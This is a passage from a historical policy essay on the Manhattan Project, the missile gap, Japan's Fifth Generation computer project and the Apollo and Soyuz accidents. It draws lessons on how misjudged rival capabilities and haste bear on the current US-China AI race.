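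The money already spent also made the project easier to continue. Groves had spent $1.49 billion by the end of March 1945 and expected the total to reach $1.95 billion by the end of June, a few weeks before the first bombs were due. Someone who would have refused to pay $1.95 billion for a bomb in 1942 might still have paid the last $460 million in 1945.

Rotblat left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He asked to leave when he learned that Germany had given up its project. Most colleagues who shared his doubts told him they stayed out of scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Security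 officers forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues could not consider them.

Rotblat's story may be less simple than he told it four decades later. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the British pushed him out because they were quarrelling with Groves over French scientists and wanted to remove people without British nationality from their delegation. If Brown is right, even the best-known resignation was only partly a response to the news about Germany.

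Fear of Germany probably did more to start the project than to finish it. Belfield suggests that this fear brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because the United States would have struggled to justify such spending in peacetime. The figure is a guess, and the MAUD committee had already seen a reason to build the bomb after the war. Germany wasn't building a bomb, but the project clearly helped the Soviet Union build one sooner. Soviet spies had been seeking the project's secrets since at least 1943, and what they learned contributed to the Soviet bomb test in 1949.

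### Sputnik and Khrushchev's boasts

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. On 4 October it used a rocket of the same type, the R-7, to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Radio amateurs around the world could hear its signal, so people could confirm the launch without relying on Moscow. The launch proved that the Soviet Union could build a very powerful rocket, but not how many such rockets it had or whether they could hit a target.

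Sputnik shocked the American public more than it shocked President Eisenhower, whose intelligence agencies had told him to expect a Soviet satellite. Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* quotes an aide who said Eisenhower thought the satellite mattered mainly for what it showed about Soviet long-range missiles. A month after the launch, a panel he had appointed to study civil defence warned of a coming Soviet advantage in the Gaither report and urged the government to plan for 600 ICBMs instead of 80. The report was secret, but the press soon learned its main conclusions.

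The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In November 1959 he said that one factory had made 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. Outsiders could not check either claim, so neither should have carried much weight on its own. But Sputnik had shown that Soviet engineers could do what many Americans had thought beyond them, which made his false claims about missile numbers easier to believe.

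### The forecasts and the missiles

In December 1957 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 prototype ICBMs at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought it could field 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Weapons and Warfare gives an Air Force forecast from November 1959, and a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives the forecasts made in 1960. Gresham, a military writer, gives the figure from the June 1961 estimate. Two State Department collections, both under the title *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, contain the September estimate and the Air Force's dissent from it.

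| When and by whom | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| November 1959, Air Force intelligence chief | 185 | 640 |
| 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, joint estimate | 50–100 | |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10–25 | |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 50 | 250 |
| Actual number | About 4 | |

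The analysts had very little evidence, and one early *National Intelligence Estimate* rested on four to six Soviet test flights. From such tests they judged what Soviet industry could build if Moscow gave missiles priority, and readers easily mistook this for a forecast. Politicians then compared the possible Soviet force with the one the United States had planned. A CIA paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), names this comparison as one cause of the scare. In *What was the Missile Gap?*, the CIA still calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The agency was judging its own work, but its view is defensible because the Soviet Union had tested a working ICBM first and could have built many more.

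Each service's forecast of Soviet ICBMs supported its own case for funding. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American ICBMs, gave the highest numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This doesn't prove anyone lied, because analysts can sincerely prefer evidence that helps their employer. According to CIA (1975), a history of the agency's missile estimates, the dispute with the Air Force over how many ICBMs Moscow intended to build began with the estimates of late 1959.

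The estimates also suited the opposition. Senator John F. Kennedy spoke of a "missile gap" in August 1958, as he prepared for re-election, and raised it again in his 1960 presidential campaign. According to Military Wiki, the columnist Joseph Alsop cited secret intelligence that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, against 130 American ones. Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that cast doubt on such figures, but he would not reveal them, and his reassurances convinced few people. The planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and his own intelligence agencies still expected a large Soviet force, so Weapons and Warfare goes too far in claiming that he knew Khrushchev was lying.

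### What the satellites showed

The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when a missile brought one down. That August the first successful flight of Corona, a secret American satellite programme, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The R-7 was so large that it had to travel by rail, and analysts could therefore search along the railways for the enormous launch sites it needed. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, supplied documents that helped them interpret the photographs.

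The September 1961 estimate made a "sharp downward revision", to between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, later remembered the estimate as four missiles at one site, Plesetsk. Four is close to the real number, but it was not the official estimate. The photographs did support the high estimates of medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union had built a large force of them, which could reach Europe but couldn't hit America from Soviet soil.

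Ellsberg concluded that the Soviet leaders could not have been planning world conquest, since they had passed up their only chance to gain a decisive lead. A less flattering explanation is that the R-7 took hours to prepare for launch and its sites were expensive and easy to bomb, so the Soviet Union built only a few and waited for a better missile, the R-16. In October 1960, hurrying to launch the first R-16 before the anniversary of the Bolshevik revolution, engineers repaired a fully fuelled rocket on its pad. It exploded and killed dozens of people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces.

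### The American build-up and the road to Cuba

By late 1961 the United States had about 40 ICBMs, ten times the Soviet number. It kept building anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had wanted to match the American force to the Soviet one, but he depended on estimates from the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, whose leader wanted some 10,000 Minutemen, according to Gresham. There were also good military reasons to buy some Minutemen, which used solid fuel and sat in protected silos, so they were harder to destroy in a surprise attack than earlier missiles.

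McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. He had an interest in blaming uncertainty rather than his own decisions, but he was well placed to judge because he had set the size of the force. The corrected estimates of 1961 showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had, but he still did not know how many it would build by the time the American missiles were ready.

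On 21 October 1961, US Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric publicly announced that the United States had far more nuclear strength than the Soviet Union. The speech exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a Communist Party congress, four days after he had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin. Khrushchev had already announced, on 17 October, the nuclear test that took place on 30 October and remains the largest in history. Belfield therefore cannot be right to treat the test as an immediate reply to Gilpatric's speech.

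The missile gap has a stronger link to the Cuban crisis. In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba, with 40 launchers planned. He had plenty of these missiles but few ICBMs, so basing them in Cuba was a quick way to threaten American cities. The American build-up and the exposure of his bluff about Soviet missile strength made this more attractive. But he also wanted to protect Cuba, which US-backed Cuban exiles had invaded in 1961, and he resented American missiles in Turkey. Historians still disagree about which motive mattered most, so the missile gap is best seen as one of several causes of the crisis.

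The Soviet build-up came later. In 1963 American analysts expected 205 to 235 Soviet launchers by mid-1964 and 250 to 350 a year later, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*. The mid-1964 estimate was higher than the CIA's earlier forecast for mid-1961, but only about half its forecast for mid-1963. American missiles and its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis gave the Soviet Union reasons to hurry, though it would have built some ICBMs anyway.

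### Why the mistakes lasted

Groves could accept that a German bomb was unlikely and still think it right to continue. Suppose facing a German bomb unprepared would be 50 times as bad as building an American one unnecessarily. Then building is worthwhile whenever the chance of a German bomb is above 2%, so evidence that cuts the chance from 50% to 5% would not change the decision. As the project nears completion, the remaining cost falls, and a smaller chance is enough to justify continuing.

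This calculation leaves out the harm the programme itself may do, such as helping a third country get the weapon. If that harm is nine times the wasted cost, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%, and the same evidence would be a reason to stop. A government that counts only the danger of falling behind will therefore race on very weak evidence. The people best placed to estimate the other dangers often work on the programme, and secrecy can keep them from learning that the rival has stopped, or from telling their colleagues.

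Honest announcements of restraint can also fail to reassure a rival. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also describes an earlier "bomber gap", when American estimates put Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds. In 1956 there were only about 30 of the model the Americans feared.

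These cases do not show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. American officials underestimated the Soviet Union, which built an atomic bomb much sooner than they expected. When a reader objected that Belfield's essay had chosen two cases that supported his warning and mentioned contrary ones only briefly, Belfield agreed that he had not established a general pattern. Another reader accused him of hindsight, and he conceded that the scientists were arguably right to start the Manhattan Project given what they knew. His criticism is stronger for 1944 and 1961, when the programmes continued after new information arrived.

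### How far the comparison with AI goes

Belfield wrote in 2022 that well-meaning researchers might back an American crash programme for AGI because they wrongly believed that China had one. A congressional commission proposed such a programme two years later. Belfield's benchmark for a crash programme was the Manhattan Project's peak budget of 0.4% of national income, equivalent to about $84 billion a year. Four American companies together spent more than four times that on AI in 2025 without any such programme. His warning is therefore less relevant to whether Americans spend heavily on AI than to whether fear of China makes them less careful about what they build.

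Outsiders can correct mistakes about a published AI model much faster than the CIA could count Soviet missiles. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years, whereas government testers soon corrected the first impressions of Kimi K3.

An unreleased model is as hard to assess from outside as a Soviet missile factory was before the Corona satellites, because photographs of a data centre don't show how well the training went. Counting models is also less useful than counting missiles was in 1961. Four ICBMs were a much smaller threat than 200, but a developer that trains one dangerous model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, the clue that Flerov noticed in 1942. That clue is now ambiguous because many companies keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

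In 1961 the American government owned the satellite photographs of Soviet missile sites, so Kennedy's administration could choose when to reveal what they showed. The best information about AI belongs to companies, which have commercial reasons to exaggerate a rival's strength or their own. A government that relies on their estimates is in much the same position as McNamara was when he relied on the Air Force.

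China may now be more likely than the United States to overestimate its rival. American companies have released very capable models and say that stronger ones are coming, much as Khrushchev made claims about Soviet missiles after the launch of Sputnik. The companies' claims may be accurate, unlike Khrushchev's, but officials in Beijing cannot test them until the models are released.

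## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the programmes it set off

At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japan told an audience that included foreign specialists about its plan for a ten-year national project to build a new kind of computer that could reason and converse. Within three years, the United States, Britain and the European Community had all started new computing programmes. Backers of these programmes cited Japan, though many of them had wanted the money before Japan's announcement.

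### What Japan announced

The project came from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had helped build up Japan's steel, car and memory chip industries. The first four generations of computers used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. Warren (1982), in *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*, described the fifth as a set of "highly innovative computer systems for the 1990s". MITI and Japanese companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to develop them. According to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, the computers' main function would be logical inference from stored knowledge, and their language would be logic programming.

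In logic programming, the programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine looks for a proof, whereas in most programming languages the programmer tells the machine which steps to take. Given the facts that Aiko is a parent of Jun and Jun is a parent of Mari, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can prove that Aiko is Mari's grandparent. Each step in a proof counts as one logical inference. Workstations of the early 1980s could perform about 100,000 inferences a second, and MITI wanted a prototype that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion. ICOT planned to reach that speed by having many processors work on a problem at once.

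ICOT opened in April 1982. The magazine article *Generation Gap* reported that its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, chose 40 researchers from companies and government laboratories, all under 35, and put the ten-year budget at £330 million. The project cost much less. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total of ¥54.15 billion for 1982 to 1992, which it converts to $417 million at 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 exchange rate, the total would have been about $220 million, or £125 million. IBM spent nearly seven times that on research and development in 1982 alone.

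MITI promised to share the results internationally, partly to answer the accusation that Japan used foreign knowledge without contributing any. Foreign researchers could visit ICOT and read its reports. While visiting in 1982, the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro invented a programming language that changed the project's direction. Outsiders could therefore learn about ICOT's goals and progress, but nobody could know whether the approach would work.

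### How Americans used the announcement

Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, feared that Japan would bring American ideas to market first and wrote to warn the heads of computer companies. Partly in response, William Norris of Control Data called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982 (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint research company that opened in September 1983 with 19 members and spent about $300 million over the next eight years. These companies already had reason to cooperate because Japanese chipmakers had been taking their customers. Congress helped in 1984 by cutting potential antitrust damages for joint research ventures by two thirds.

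The main public response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, thought the cuts of the 1970s had left the field underfunded, and he wanted more money for chips, computer architecture and AI. His suggestion reached DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in autumn 1981, just as Japan was announcing its project. Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence.

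Drafts of DARPA's plan named different rivals. In September 1982 Kahn proposed spending $648 million to $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. In the May 1983 draft, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the reason to act. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), published that October, argued from military needs, and its executive summary does not mention Japan. It asked for about $600 million over five years and promised a self-driving military vehicle, a computerised assistant for combat pilots and a system to help commanders manage a naval battle. Kahn's three research subjects stayed in every version, which suggests that he had not chosen them because of Japan.

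Cooper and Kahn went to Japan and concluded that it was far behind the United States and had taken the wrong technical path. Cooper still invoked the Japanese threat in Congress. He later admitted to Roland and Shiman, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." He claimed that he had made the trip specifically to gather material for that argument.

Japan was the argument that did most to persuade Congress to fund the programme. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million Cooper wanted for the first year. Congress approved the programme, and President Reagan signed the budget on 8 December 1983. Reagan was already increasing military spending sharply, so DARPA would probably have got some version of the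 programme without the Japanese threat, but the threat may have made approval faster or more generous.

### The book that alarmed Congress

Much of the alarm in Congress came from *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. After visiting Japan, they argued that the country was about to take over AI, another technology invented in the United States, and that Americans did not see the danger. They connected this to power as well as trade, and their magazine article *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) began with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu on the value of knowledge in war.

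Feigenbaum also testified to a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing" and suggested DARPA as one of the institutions that could respond to Japan. Many computer scientists derided him as an alarmist. He stood to gain from a response, because DARPA had long funded his research and he had helped found two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, that later won work under Strategic Computing. His alarm may still have been sincere. Dertouzos shared it, and Japan had overtaken American companies in memory chips within a decade.

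Feigenbaum and Cooper had both seen the Japanese effort firsthand, but they disagreed about how dangerous it was. Feigenbaum warned members of Congress in public. Cooper had no reason to volunteer his doubts, because alarm about Japan was helping him get his budget.

### Britain and the European Community

Japan invited Britain to take part in the Fifth Generation project. A British delegation of officials, academics and businesspeople went to the Tokyo conference and decided that Britain would do better to copy the approach than to join. The government set up a committee chaired by John Alvey, a director of British Telecom, "in response to the Japanese programme" (Alvey, 1983, *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*).

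Britain was already paying for research on many of the subjects in Japan's plan. In July 1982 the industry minister John Butcher told Parliament that this support existed "in a rather fragmentary way" and mentioned a £55 million scheme as one source of funding (Hansard, 1982). Logic programming came partly from British universities, so Japan's plan gave researchers there a strong argument for more money.

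Alvey's committee reported that October and proposed spending £350 million. In February 1983, another minister, Kenneth Baker, said the government was still considering its response and had consulted widely with companies because the plan would determine much of the industry's research (Hansard, 1983). The Alvey Programme began later that year, with £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986). The programme covered chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and the ways people interact with computers, which made it broader than the Japanese project.

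The European Community launched its own programme, ESPRIT, in 1984, with a budget of 1.5 billion ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro) over five years. The companies taking part paid half. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had begun bringing together the heads of Europe's largest electronics companies before the Tokyo conference. Their companies were losing ground to American as well as Japanese competitors, so he would have had a case for ESPRIT without the Fifth Generation project, but the project helped him persuade governments.

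| Programme | Began | Money | What its backers already wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 1983 | About $300 million from companies over eight years | Protection from Japanese chipmakers |
| Strategic Computing | 1983 | $600 million planned over five years, about $1 billion spent over ten | More research funding after the cuts of the 1970s |
| Alvey | 1983 | £200 million public and £150 million private over five years | More support for British computing research |
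| ESPRIT | 1984 | 750 million ECU public and as much private over five years | Joint research by European companies |

Strategic Computing alone cost more than twice as much as the Fifth Generation project, even at Ishikawa's higher dollar figure.

### What the money produced

By 1992 ICOT had built five models of parallel computer for logical inference, with their own operating system and a programming language called KL1. Its researchers also wrote a database system, a theorem prover and a program for legal reasoning. ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* claims that its hardware and operating system together made the fastest machine for processing symbols, such as words and logical statements, instead of numbers.

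Few people wanted to buy such a machine. Ordinary microprocessors were getting roughly 50% faster each year, so a special computer that took three years to design had to be more than three times as fast as the chips on sale at the start just to match those on sale at the end. Sun's workstations and computers with Intel chips improved quickly because millions of customers paid for the next design. ICOT also had trouble combining logic with parallel processing. To run efficiently on many processors, KL1 followed one line of reasoning and dropped the alternatives, which gave up much of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive.

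In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) put the project's economic effect at "probably close to zero" but expected it to become enormous in the long run. He praised the gains from parallel processing and thought the public had mistaken a general vision for the project's actual targets. His prediction has not come true so far. The models in today's US-China race are neural networks that learn from data and owe little to logic programming.

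Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend the project by arguing that it was meant to do basic research for the international community and never to make Japanese industry more competitive. MITI's promise to share the results supports this. But another review, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, found that MITI had organised it more like an industrial development project, with milestones and hardware planned years in advance. Foreign governments could easily have mistaken it for an industrial project.

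Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence that DARPA had promised. Its self-driving vehicle was expected to need software that applied about 7,000 rules a second, but existing systems managed 50 to 100. Roland and Shiman credit the programme with some remarkable technical successes. Its managers eventually dropped machine intelligence as the goal and continued the stronger parts as research on high-performance computing.

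Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, dissented from an official review in December 1984. He doubted that AI was ready for the uses DARPA had chosen and feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists". He recommended building on powerful microcomputers, the kind of hardware that commercial demand was already improving and that later overtook ICOT's machines.

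The European programmes are harder to judge because they paid for many separate projects. *Alvey Programme*, an encyclopedia entry, records that British funding shrank from 1988. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies behind the Fifth Generation, bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker, which had taken part in Alvey. The European Community renewed ESPRIT until 1998. MCC closed in 2000.

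### How far the precedent applies

The Fifth Generation project shows that an untested plan can lead rival governments to spend public money. Like Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence, it described machines that did not yet exist. Foreign governments took it seriously largely because Japan had already succeeded in cars and memory chips. They spent most of the money on their own priorities. Neither DARPA nor the Alvey committee adopted ICOT's design as its main plan, so the announcement affected budgets more than the direction of research.

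The response was also slow. Congress funded Strategic Computing more than two years after the Tokyo conference, and ESPRIT took even longer. Companies in the current race can react much faster because they pay for most of the work themselves and do not need a legislature's approval. An announcement that persuades a government to spend another billion also changes much less now, because American companies already spend so much on AI. American developers could test DeepSeek's R1, but Japan had nothing in 1981 that a rival could test.

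The case offers little evidence about whether competition makes developers less careful, because neither ICOT's success nor its failure threatened a disaster for both countries. Japan would lose some money if the project failed, and American companies might lose customers if it succeeded. In models of risky races, teams gain speed by giving up safety. Here a team could hurry without giving up any, since there was no safety testing to cut.

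Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group founded by researchers worried about nuclear war, did object to the American programme on safety grounds. It argued that Strategic Computing would lead to weapons that chose their own targets. The group had some reason for concern, because DARPA predicted in its plan that defence against nuclear missiles would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, since people could not react quickly enough. But this danger came from the military uses DARPA had chosen, and Japan's civilian project had no such uses.

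## The Moon race and its fatal accidents

Teams hurrying to reach the Moon, unlike those hurrying to build a Fifth Generation computer, had safety tests they could skip. In early 1967 a fire killed three American astronauts, and less than three months later a crash landing killed a Soviet cosmonaut. Both spacecraft already had a record of faults. It is harder to show that the race was to blame. After the fire, NASA, the American space agency, stopped flying crews for about twenty months and still reached the Moon first.

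### From Gagarin's flight to Kennedy's deadline

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. President Kennedy had been in office less than three months, and the historian Logsdon, in *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, describes his early signals about crewed spaceflight as ambiguous. Kennedy at first put off deciding on a Moon landing because it was estimated to cost more than $20 billion, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. A week later, as an invasion of Cuba by US-backed exiles failed at the Bay of Pigs, he asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson for a plan.

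In *Memorandum for Vice President*, dated 20 April, Kennedy (1961) asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon or a Moon landing. He wanted a programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked what it would cost and whether people were working 24 hours a day, but none of his questions concerned science or crew safety.

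In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, NASA's deputy administrator, Dryden, answered that the Soviets were certain to be first with a space laboratory, but that the United States might win a race to land people on the Moon. NASA already planned to do this between 1970 and 1975. Aiming for 1967 would raise the cost of its ten-year programme from $22.3 billion to $33.7 billion. In *Evaluation of Space Program*, Johnson (1961) told Kennedy on 28 April that America could "conceivably be first" by 1966 or 1967. A day later, in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun (1961) called the chance of landing first "excellent". He thought a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so their head start would matter less.

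On 25 May, six weeks after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out". He requested $531 million more in the first year and an estimated $7 billion to $9 billion over the next five, according to the full speech in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*. NASA's *President Kennedy and Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev* records that the agency's budget then rose by 89% and by another 101% the following year, which together almost quadrupled it.

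Gagarin's flight therefore had a much larger effect than the boasts and plans in other races. It probably brought the Moon landing forward by years, although the failure in Cuba also made Kennedy want a success. The flight may have saved more time than NASA's plan for 1970 to 1975 suggests, because President Eisenhower had never agreed to pay for that plan. Kennedy's announcement had a slower effect in Moscow. Soviet leaders did not approve a programme to land a cosmonaut on the Moon until August 1964, so for three years the Americans were hurrying towards a goal their rival had not adopted.

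### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their Apollo capsule at Cape Kennedy, about a month before their planned launch, when a fire broke out. It burned for about 25 seconds, and all three died from inhaling toxic gases.

The official investigation could not identify the exact source of the fire. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* names an electrical arc in wiring near the cabin floor as the most probable one. The board was surer about why the fire was fatal:

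- NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, which makes many materials burn fiercely.
- The cabin contained a lot of flammable material close to possible sources of ignition.
- The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut.
- Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, so no fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by.

The board also found signs of haste. North American Aviation delivered the capsule in August 1966 with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out. Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!* reports that NASA engineers uncovered nearly 20,000 failures. Floyd Thompson, who chaired the board, told senators that the programme manager had judged it time to ship the capsule "in order to keep things moving properly". But according to other testimony in the same hearings, printed in the U.S. Senate's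 *Apollo Accident*, workers had completed every order affecting safety in pure oxygen before the first crewed tests. NASA issued 209 pages of changes to the test procedure on the evening before the fire. The board believed these changes did not contribute to the accident, though they came too late for staff to learn them properly.

NASA's head, James Webb, gave better evidence of schedule pressure. In November 1967 he told senators that the redesigned capsule included some improvements that NASA had known about before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of flammable material as an example of the changes, but didn't make clear whether NASA had put that one off. After the fire, the flight director Gene Kranz told his team in a speech, "We were too gung-ho about the schedule", according to *NASA Exploration Plans*, his 2019 testimony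 to a Senate subcommittee.

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) instead attributes the fire to "overconfidence and complacency". NASA had used pure oxygen throughout the Mercury and Gemini programmes without a fatal fire. According to Time's *Locking the Fire Doors*, NASA's deputy administrator, Robert Seamans, admitted that six years of successful flights had dulled the agency's alertness. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to open, partly because NASA feared that a quick-opening one might come open in space. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, testified that he had never seen NASA knowingly sacrifice crew safety to an operational need, and said that he would have entered the capsule that morning.

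NASA had commissioned research on fires in oxygen, and in September 1966 a General Electric executive had warned the Apollo spacecraft manager about fires on the ground, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team that cuts its safety level knows what it is giving up, whereas NASA seems to have misjudged how safe it was. A tight schedule can make such a mistake more likely even if nobody orders people to ignore a danger, because they have less time to reconsider a familiar method. That would reconcile Borman's testimony with Webb's.

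In 1965, a review led by General Samuel Phillips reported "little confidence" that NASA's contractor, North American, would meet its commitments, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*. NASA did not tell Congress about the review. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it after the fire, officials said they knew of no such report, and Congress first got a copy through unofficial channels.

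### Soyuz 1

Soviet cosmonauts had not flown since March 1965, while American astronauts had completed ten Gemini missions. The Soviet Union wanted to use its new spacecraft, Soyuz, to catch up. It planned to test Soyuz by launching two of them, docking them in orbit and moving two cosmonauts from one to the other. The uncrewed tests had gone badly. In November 1966 the first Soyuz, named Kosmos 133, could not control its orientation properly and self-destructed during its return. In December another was lost when its escape system fired on the launch pad. In February 1967 a hole burned through Kosmos 140 during its return.

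Vladimir Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967. One of its two solar panels failed to open, and mission control cancelled the second launch and ordered him home. At seven kilometres, a small parachute failed to pull the main one out of its container. The reserve parachute opened at about 1.5 kilometres but tangled, and the capsule hit the ground at about 60 metres a second, according to Universe Magazine. The investigation commission, whose report The Space Review summarises, concluded that the small parachute had most likely not pulled hard enough.

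Curious Droid, a hobbyist site, says the hole in Kosmos 140's hull helped to hide this parachute fault. The usual explanation is that cabin air pressure squeezed the parachute container on Soyuz 1. Kosmos 140 had lost its air through the hole, so its parachute came out easily. If that is right, one more uncrewed flight with an intact hull would probably have exposed the fault before it killed anyone. This makes Soyuz 1 a stronger case than Apollo 1 for the claim that haste led to a death.

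The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the arms and space industries, reportedly pressed the chief designer, Vasily Mishin, to attempt the docking despite the failed tests. Much of the evidence for this pressure comes from participants' later accounts. The Apollo fire may have increased the pressure by offering Moscow a chance to retake the lead while the Americans were grounded. Soviet officials evidently did not see the fire as a reason to wait for a successful test of their own.

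The more dramatic stories about warnings are disputed. In one, cosmonauts or engineers wrote a ten-page document listing the faults, and Gagarin tried to get it to Brezhnev. Curious Droid says only that they "supposedly" did. The best-known version depends on a former KGB officer's recollections, published three decades later, which the space historian Asif Siddiqi has questioned. Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* attributes the many rumours about the flight to Soviet secrecy. The official record of failed tests is enough to question the decision to launch, even without these stories.

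### The pause that did not lose the race

The next American crew flew on Apollo 7 in October 1968, more than twenty months after the fire. NASA gave the capsule a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced or moved flammable materials, protected the wiring and pipes, and set up a flight safety office independent of the people running the missions. It also burned full-scale models of the cabin to test the changes. By January 1968 the Senate committee expected the first crewed flight to be 17 or 18 months late and put the rise in Apollo's estimated cost at $472 million, about 2% of the total.

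Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline. After the capsule fire, NASA had delayed crewed flights instead of making a few quick repairs and flying again, which suggests that racing does not always override caution. The delay was feasible partly because other parts of the programme were also late. *Chariots for Apollo* notes that the accident gave NASA more time to work on the lunar lander, the giant Saturn V rocket, the computers and the simulators. NASA also launched the first Saturn V, without a crew, in November 1967. The landing might therefore have come little earlier without the fire.

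NASA was also lucky that the Soviets had to pause. Komarov's death stopped Soviet crewed flights for eighteen months, and Drew Ex Machina's *Soyuz 3* (2018) describes both countries as ready to resume in October 1968. NASA deserves credit for deciding to rebuild the capsule before it knew that the Soviets would have to stop too. But because both countries paused, the outcome doesn't show how far a twenty-month pause would set a country back if its rival kept going.

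The deadline stayed in place after the accident. The Senate committee thought that safety should come before target dates, but defended the 1969 date because a programme without a schedule would take ever more time and money. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that the date was not "immutable" and that a later landing would not be a disaster.

### Why Apollo 8 went to the Moon

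In August 1968, before any crew had flown in an Apollo capsule, NASA officials began planning to send Apollo 8 to the Moon that December. Frank Borman, who commanded the mission, remembered his boss, Deke Slayton, telling him the CIA had word that the Soviets would send a flight around the Moon before the end of the year. Smithsonian Magazine's *To Boldly Go* reports that the CIA was regularly briefing NASA's administrator, James Webb, on Soviet plans.

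NASA's records suggest that the main reason was instead a delay to the lunar lander. The lander intended for the first crewed test reached Florida in June with so many defects that it could not fly until early 1969. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, had two good capsules and nothing for them to dock with. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, he thought in July of sending one to the Moon without a lander, because waiting would have threatened the deadline. The Space Review found no mention of Soviet plans in the official records of the decision or in Low's diary. Claims that the Soviet flights drove the decision come mostly from memoirs and interviews.

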